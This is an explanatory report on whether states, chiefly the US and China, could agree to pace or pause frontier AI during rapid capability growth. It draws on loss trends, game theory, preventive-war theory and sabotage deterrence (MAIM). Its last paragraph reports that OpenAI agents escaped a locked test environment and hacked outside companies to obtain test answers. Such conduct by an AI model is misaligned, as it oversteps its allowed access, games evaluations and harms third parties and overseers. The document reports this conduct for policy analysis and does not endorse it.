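# Feasibility of international agreements on AI development during rapid capability growth

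## What would states be agreeing to, and what makes the timing hard?

In an international agreement on AI development, states would accept limits on how they, or companies on their territory, build the most capable AI systems. The United States and China matter most because most of the leading developers work there. Interest in such limits grew quickly during 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI systems, according to the Washington think tank IFP. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported low expectations of any serious accord.

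Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Unreleased models matter because a company can use them internally, for instance to build the next model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. It is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking chips above all, because chips come from a narrow supply chain, whereas a developer may be able to spread one training run over many data centres. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human experts in nearly every domain. States care about it because the first to build it might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on rivals.

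Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI. IFP divides that work into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth trying). A system good at both can help build a better successor, which can immediately start on the next one. If this loop made progress twelve times faster, a year of progress at the present rate would take a month, and a rival one month behind would trail by as much as a rival one year behind does now.

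Whether the loop could run that fast depends on its slowest part. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If 90 percent of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job goes only about five times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude writes so much code that human review has already become the constraint, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Experiments are also limited by the supply of chips, which faster researchers do not increase.

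Estimates of the combined effect differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observes among its staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, disagrees, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster and would much more than double if they worked forty times faster.

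Forecasts of full automation vary too. IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect it by 2028. It also cites a simple model from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which AI can do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP adds that full automation might only continue the present trend, for example if training data ran short. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, concluded that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Governments would therefore have to decide whether to negotiate before they knew how fast AI would advance.

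### How fast capability is rising

The most striking recent evidence of rapid capability growth, a period in which a lead of a few months could matter strategically, comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed the measure as a common yardstick for developers (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before:

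L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of pieces of text and p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

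*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than two and a half years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

It is less clear that AI doing research caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) suggested instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed work then arrived all at once around March 2026. If so, the steep stretch is a one-off catch-up and the curve should flatten, whereas if automated research is the cause, the curve should stay steep or steepen. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right. Mowshowitz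 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, took the data as further evidence of acceleration, but noted that differences in data and training methods make scores hard to compare between companies, and that OpenAI's test set is small.

Loss also doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to teach it to reason and act. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

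Measures of what finished models can do are more mixed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. According to IFP, Epoch's data showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper line. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 each got one doubling from the same technique. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output, which might explain why the loss figures break from their trend while the capability indices do not.

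A more direct measure is the share of research that AI already does. The Chinese technology site IT Home (2026) reports in *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D* that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, grouped them, and rated each group from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). None of the work reached 5. Claude itself did the rating, so the 26 percent figure deserves some suspicion, but the increase is harder to dismiss because a constant bias could not produce such a large rise in six months.

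### How far ahead is the United States?

Volz and Metz reported in September 2026 that Western experts generally put the leading American models around six months ahead of the Chinese ones. *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (Stenlund, 2026) had put the gap at four months in July. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of three to twelve months in a 2026 report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation.

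Other estimates measure the gap in test scores instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence found a performance gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Models can trail by many months and still score only slightly lower, particularly on tests where the best models already do well and have little room to improve.

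Which skill is measured matters even more. In July, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model. It scored 32.2 percent, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A general-purpose ranking would hide this gap in hacking, a skill that defence ministries care about.

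Most of these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI's loss record includes one such internal model. The lead that matters for an agreement is the gap between the best systems each side has, so it could be larger or smaller than any published figure.

Six months seems a reasonable central estimate of the follower's lag, but the gap in ability this represents depends on the pace of progress. On OpenAI's loss measure, six months of progress amounted to about 0.011 at the 2022–2025 rate and about 0.078 at the rate since February 2026. A follower that stays six months behind can therefore fall further behind in ability, and a leader may see more to lose by waiting.

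### Kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest

AI agreements could range from a telephone line between governments to a shared laboratory. The table orders the main options by how much freedom each state would give up.

| Agreement | What each side would promise | What the other side would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | To give warning when an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm across borders | Very little |
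| Shared red lines | Never to do certain things, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Specific systems or actions, often secret ones |
| Testing standards | To put new models through agreed tests | That the tests were sound and the tested model was the real one |
| Pacing | To develop AI more slowly than it could | The speed of progress, including inside companies |
| Pause | To halt work that raises frontier capability for a time | That no forbidden training or research is under way |
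| Joint project | To build frontier AI together and give up separate efforts | Almost everything, including the absence of a secret rival project |

Pacing is different from a pause, though people often confuse the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown but said explicitly that pacing would not halt training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. IFP proposes a more conditional approach, which would identify the automated research activities that carry severe risk and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would shift staff and chips towards applications or safety work. IFP notes that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today.

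An agreement to pace AI development needs a measure of progress that every party accepts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica highlights two from Anthropic's response. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. In both cases, capability would keep rising while companies stayed within the limit.

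A pause is easier to define than a slowdown, since "none" is a clearer limit than "not too fast", but states would give up more and a state that cheated would gain more. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American. The company does not favour pausing alone, which by The Next Web's account of its position would simply change who leads.

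### Four tests of feasibility

An agreement is feasible, in the sense used from here on, if it passes four tests.

A deal passes the preference test if each party would rather have it than race. The leader has to give up some of the value of being ahead, and the follower has to accept terms that may keep it in second place. A deal that is good for the world on average can fail this test if it is bad for either of them.

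The checking test concerns verification, which means confirming that another party is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart studied three things that states might want to confirm: where AI chips are, whether known chips are being used for a large training run, and whether test results come from the real model. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, if governments let them in. Most other methods still needed years of research and development in November 2024, when Scher and Thiergart were writing.

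Then comes the response test. Breakout is a secret or sudden resumption of forbidden development by a party to an agreement. The response window is the time a complying party has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its strategic position. The deal passes only if

time to detect + time to act < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage.

Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a secret programme, governments need two more to act, and a cheating state needs twelve months to get far enough ahead. The complying states are safe, with eight months to spare. If automated research made the cheating state's work four times faster, it would need only three months, and a response that still took four would come a month too late.

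An agreement passes the timing test if states can conclude it, and build the means of checking it, before AI passes the threshold it was meant to guard. If company leaders' forecast of 2028 is right, work on any verification technology that takes two years to develop has to be under way already. If full automation comes in 2032 or later, or changes little when it comes, ordinary diplomacy may be quick enough.

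### Two simple games

Two simple game theory models show why people who agree on all of this can still disagree about what an agreement needs. In each, states A and B simultaneously choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The basic logic depends only on how the payoffs rank, and their sizes are illustrative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each state is to race while the other holds back.

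| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had held back. Trust does not help, because a state has the strongest reason to cheat when it is certain the other will hold back. The agreement therefore has to change the payoffs. Suppose checks catch a cheat with probability q, and the response reduces the cheat's payoff by F. Cheating on a restrained partner then yields 5 − qF on average, so restraint is the better choice when qF is greater than 2. If the chance of detection is 50%, F must exceed 4.

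The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state that expects its rival to show restraint has no reason to cheat, because mutual restraint is worth 4 to it and racing alone is worth 3. It races only if it fears that its rival will. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A shows restraint when p is above two thirds. The agreement must therefore reassure each state that the other will show restraint, and it does not need heavy penalties.

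The table that fits depends on what a state expects from winning the race alone. A government that believes it could control superintelligence and use it to gain a decisive advantage has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks a hurried superintelligence might escape everyone's control, including its own, has payoffs closer to those of the stag hunt. More detailed models of AI races add unequal starting positions and repeated moves, but this disagreement about what winning would bring remains. If A has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and B has stag hunt payoffs, A will race whatever it expects B to do, and B, knowing this, will race too. Reassurance is then not enough, and the deal needs penalties that A finds credible, even though B would keep its word without them if it expected A to do the same.

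## Why might a sudden jump in AI capability destabilise relations between states?

The two games above assume that neither state's strength changes while they bargain. During rapid capability growth it would change, perhaps within months, and a state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to act this year. Political scientists first worked out this logic for armies, territory and nuclear weapons, and it was applied to AI much later.

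### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War harms even the winner. If two governments can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and avoid the fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to do this. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and may gain by bluffing. They can also face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown.

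The commitment problem arises because no court or police force holds states to their promises. A rising state can offer a declining one generous terms now, but both know it can demand better terms once it is strong. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war, meaning a war to stop another state from becoming stronger. In Fearon's account, it may do this even if it never expects an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It doesn't have to think the rising state is unusually hostile, since any state in that position would be tempted to reopen the deal.

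Fearon's main historical example is the First World War. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to use this power to coerce Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon thought Germany's worry made it more willing to risk war, though he doubted that the worry caused the war by itself.

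### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 for every remaining period. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.5, so war now is worth 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2 to it. An even split in every period would give each state 1.5, so both would prefer it to war.

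The rising state can't credibly promise that split, because it will be able to demand more after the balance of power shifts. We assume, as in Fearon's model, that it leaves the declining state only as much as that state could get by fighting. The table gives the most the declining state can hope for in each case.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
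| Peace, if its chance of winning drops at once to 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Peace, if its chance falls to 0.3 and then to 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

If the declining state's chance of winning drops suddenly to 0.1, fighting is worth nothing to it from period 2 onwards, because the expected gain only just covers the losses from war. The rising state can then take everything. Before the drop, the most the rising state can offer is the whole prize in period 1, which is worth 1.0. The declining state attacks because it expects to gain more than that by fighting.

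If the same total drop happens gradually, the declining state could still get 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 by fighting at the start of period 2, so the rising state has to leave it at least that much. Peace is then worth up to 1.4 to the declining state, which is enough to prevent war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for this kind of breakdown:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

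M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting, V is the total value they are dividing, and δ is the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows from one period to the next, and the right side measures what the two states save by staying at peace. War follows when the growth exceeds the saving.

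Powell's condition for war is harder to meet than the one in the example because it assumes the declining state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The declining state could then keep 0.2 in each later period, and even the sudden shift would not lead to war. But it would attack if the prize lasted for five periods instead of three, so a lasting advantage is more dangerous than a brief one.

For very patient states and a single permanent shift, the condition for war becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, a shift of more than 25 percentage points can cause it. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. This is a good reason to doubt that two nuclear powers would deliberately start an all-out war over AI.

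Some bargains also shift the balance of power. Fearon's example is strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. A state that gains such territory can use it to extract further concessions. Fearon later showed that states can still avoid war if small concessions change their relative power only slightly. Powell added that a concession that causes a large, sudden shift in relative power may lead to fighting. Chips resemble strategic territory because a state that gives some up in one agreement has less to bargain with in the next. The loss would matter most if the state had too few chips left to automate AI research.

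### When the shift is uncertain or hidden

The example assumes that both states know exactly what will happen. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) drops that assumption. In its model, one state already has a new military technology, and its rival has some chance of getting it too in each period. The leader finds war more attractive if it is more likely to lose its advantage, and if the loss would be larger and last longer.

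Suppose the leading state would win a war with probability 0.9 while only it has the technology, and 0.5 once its rival has it too. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and both states value the next period at 90 percent of this one. Under Bas and Coe's condition, the leader attacks if the chance of its rival acquiring the technology in the next period is above about 11 percent. Below that, the rival will probably take long enough to catch up that war isn't worthwhile for the leader.

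If the rival's chance of acquiring the technology rises over time, the leader may prefer to watch and wait until the rival is close. Waiting gives the rival a reason to hide its progress and a chance to succeed before the leader acts. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why the United States let its atomic monopoly end in 1949 without going to war, since American leaders had expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer. In their model, war can begin before either side has the technology if one state expects the balance of power to shift against it and fears a later war anyway.

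*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines states that choose whether to build up their power. If rivals can see that choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters a buildup and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

Secrecy delays war in Bas and Coe's model but can cause it in Debs and Monteiro's, because the models differ in what is secret. In Bas and Coe's model, everyone knows that a programme exists but its progress is uncertain, so the leader may never feel sure that the moment to attack has come. Debs and Monteiro's model makes the programme's existence uncertain, so even a state without one can be suspected of having it.

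The United States and China each know that the other is building frontier AI, so their current situation is closer to the one Bas and Coe describe. A pause would move them closer to the one Debs and Monteiro describe, because each would have to wonder whether the other was still training models in secret.

Uncertainty may also make states generally more cautious. According to *Peaceful Uncertainty*, earlier models predict too much war because they assume that states can foresee shifts in power. States that must estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates, fight less often, although commitment problems can still lead them to war. It is unclear how reassuring this is for AI, where a trend in OpenAI's loss record that had held for years changed within a few months.

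### How an AI race could lead to conflict

Either side in an AI race could be the declining state. Suppose the United States automates AI research first and gets the twelvefold speed-up from the earlier example. Its six-month lead would then equal six years of progress at today's pace. China would be the declining state, even if its own models were improving faster than ever. If Chinese developers were about to catch up, the United States would have the stronger reason to act before its lead disappeared.

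*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to this situation and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The argument relies mainly on the commitment problem. A government on the verge of superintelligence could promise to use it only for peaceful purposes, but its rivals would have no way to enforce the promise afterwards.

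Sabotage is more likely than open war. It destroys much less, so by Powell's logic a much smaller shift in power could make it worthwhile. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay by two researchers at the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues that frontier AI is also an easy target. The largest data centres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and are hard to bury because they give off so much heat. Security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

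Espionage could make conflict more or less likely. A state that can steal the leading state's best models has less to fear from falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' models or disrupting their work. Better security at American companies would protect the American lead, but it could make some rivals more desperate. Poor security could also be dangerous, because a leading state that expects rivals to steal its models soon has a reason to use its advantage before they do.

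Governments would probably worry most about their nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works only if each side could still strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to take that ability away. It might, for example, develop much better missile defences or cyberweapons.

Misjudgement could start a crisis even if no state was close to a sudden jump in capability. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. Much of the progress is in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged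 from three to twelve months, and most of them left out unreleased models. A government that relied on an estimate from the wrong end of that range could believe there was an emergency when there was none, or miss a real one.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this vulnerability to create stability. It describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance, so ideally no state would make one.

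Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival states would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The clearest trigger would be fully automated AI research. They want governments to discuss in advance what they would treat as intolerable, to give each other some view of their AI projects, and to avoid fortifying those projects in ways that look like preparation for a race.

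Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM would lack the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that support nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the difference between the two strategies in reply, and say that a state can stop a project without admitting that it did so.

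It is less clear why the threat of sabotage would make a state give up its programme. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as it would if a rival sabotaged it. The state might as well continue and risk the sabotage.

Whether this objection holds depends partly on what a state gains by stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and that its rivals would stop the project 80 percent of the time. Going ahead is then worth 2 on average, minus the cost of the attempt and any damage from sabotage. If stopping is worth nothing, the state goes ahead unless those losses exceed 2. If stopping is worth 3 because its rivals would stop too, the state stops. Threats of sabotage therefore look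 more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They present MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a system with better verification. They add that MAIM would help even against a state determined to race, because protecting its data centres would take money and effort away from research, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions to other governments.

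States would also have difficulty knowing when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Rehman and colleagues likewise worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race more dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM's policy of sabotaging suspicious projects, a false alarm leads more directly to an attack.

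Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits if necessary. Nobody has been able to test those projections. If superintelligence took a few months to develop, a rival would have only that long to detect the project, convince its own leaders to act and carry out the sabotage.

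Defences could also improve until sabotage no longer works as a deterrent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing, because it would slow both sides down. But they warn that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Companies already have good reasons to improve their security, including the threat from criminals and spies, so covert sabotage may not remain practical for long.

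Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. A state can threaten to retaliate, protect the project so well that an attack would probably fail, or reassure its rivals, for instance by sharing information or technology. Retaliation is difficult when the victim can't tell who was responsible, and protection may look like preparation for dominance. Reassurance avoids both difficulties, but the commitment problem returns if the leader can withdraw what it offers.

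Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to prevent it and wouldn't have to rely on the rival's promises.

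### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The case for preventive action depends on how much a state would gain by reaching superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop one new weapon after another faster than anyone else could respond, and could probably dominate its rivals completely.

For that to happen, the leader has to pull far ahead, stay ahead long enough to turn its lead into working weapons, and then overcome nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would pull far ahead, because American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into a huge one. That depends on whether chips, experiments and human review slow the research, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

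Staying ahead would also be difficult. Miles Brundage, who forecast very fast progress in the same volume as Kreps, wrote that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated states from stealing their work. He expected other states to remain close behind by default, limited mainly by the computing power they had to run what they stole. A large shortage of chips could still seriously limit China, but that is a different kind of disadvantage from having no superintelligence at all.

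Showing that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence is the hardest step in the argument. In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would be unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon also doubts that AI could provide a perfect defence against missiles. He is more worried that it would help small groups to make biological or chemical weapons.

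Fearon's argument is about AGI, and superintelligence might find methods that no human strategist has thought of, as a defender of the decisive-advantage view could argue. But an attacker would still need enough confidence in an untested plan to risk its own cities on it, and greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for tests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers. RAND goes further, suggesting that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it managed the disruption from AI better. The size of the winner's advantage also matters for agreements. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put this advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. In their model, a smaller advantage makes states willing to pause at a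 lower level of concern about losing control of AI.

A lead in AI seems likely to bring large economic and conventional military gains, but much less likely to let its holder ignore another country's nuclear weapons. This makes preventive war between nuclear powers hard to justify, but still possible. Fearon's original theory requires only that the declining state expects much worse terms in future, which a rival's lasting economic and military lead could bring even without a decisive advantage. Leaders might also act on a mistaken belief. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what governments think AI can do, and Brundage warns that a state which believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel compelled to strike first.

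### Could faster development be safer?

Kreps argues in the same collection that moving quickly to AGI might make relations between states more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and how they would respond to pressure. Shortening that period would leave governments less time to misjudge each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

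She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to forecast how a blockade would affect their opponent at home, or whether a conflict between smaller allies is likely to spread. If rival governments ran similar simulations and got similar answers, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Much of Kreps's argument depends on the assumptions that governments and competing companies can follow each other's progress, including test results and the scale of training, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, by contrast, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, there is no long period of ambiguity left to shorten, and faster development would mostly compress a few years of change into months.

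Her argument also addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. Better information would help governments that misunderstand each other, but in the worked example both states understood everything, and the declining state still attacked because power was shifting too fast. Speed would help with the commitment problem only if both sides reached AGI at nearly the same time, so that neither expected a lasting disadvantage.

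Kreps's argument for transparency is stronger, because in Debs and Monteiro's model, rivals who can see a build-up can deter it. But transparency doesn't require speed, and a race may make it harder to achieve. Brundage points out that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Kreps acknowledges that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that doesn't. She hopes states will disclose more gradually, starting with signs that others can check from outside, such as energy use.

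Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in the same volume is more pessimistic about traditional arms control. They argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry recognisable features, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts. These features could help a government tell a weapon from a civilian product, but they wouldn't show how close a rival laboratory was to automating its research.

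## How does fast progress strain relations among AI companies and with their governments?

An international agreement would bind governments, but in the United States private companies do most of the work it would limit. They own the frontier models, employ the people who know how fast those models are improving, and decide when to train the next one. If the US government promised to slow down, it would be promising on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others, and it would rely on them for much of its information about whether they had slowed down. Rapid capability growth sets these companies against each other, widens the gap between what they and officials know, and gives the government more reason to want control of what they build.

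### Why companies won't slow down alone

A company that slows down while its rivals carry on may lose customers, staff and investors to them. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only a quarter of a six-month lead over China. By this measure, a company has less room to slow down against its American rivals than the United States has against China.

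Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Because there are several companies, they would have trouble even in the more favorable stag hunt described earlier, where a player should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. Suppose a company has four rivals, each 90 percent likely to hold back, and restraint fails if any one of them races. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. That is just under two thirds, so the company races even though it expects each rival to hold back. A law that bound all five companies would remove this problem.

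Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and within weeks its shares had dipped below the $83 offering price, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But the shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced a delay to the next model, which is weak evidence that investors didn't punish the delay.

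Amodei thinks competition can also spread good safety practices. In his "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits join because of it, and Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which makes those companies more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices. If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not make up for drawing rivals into the race towards superintelligence.

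### What outsiders can't see

Two disclosures in 2026 showed how much can happen inside an AI company before outsiders know about it. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026).

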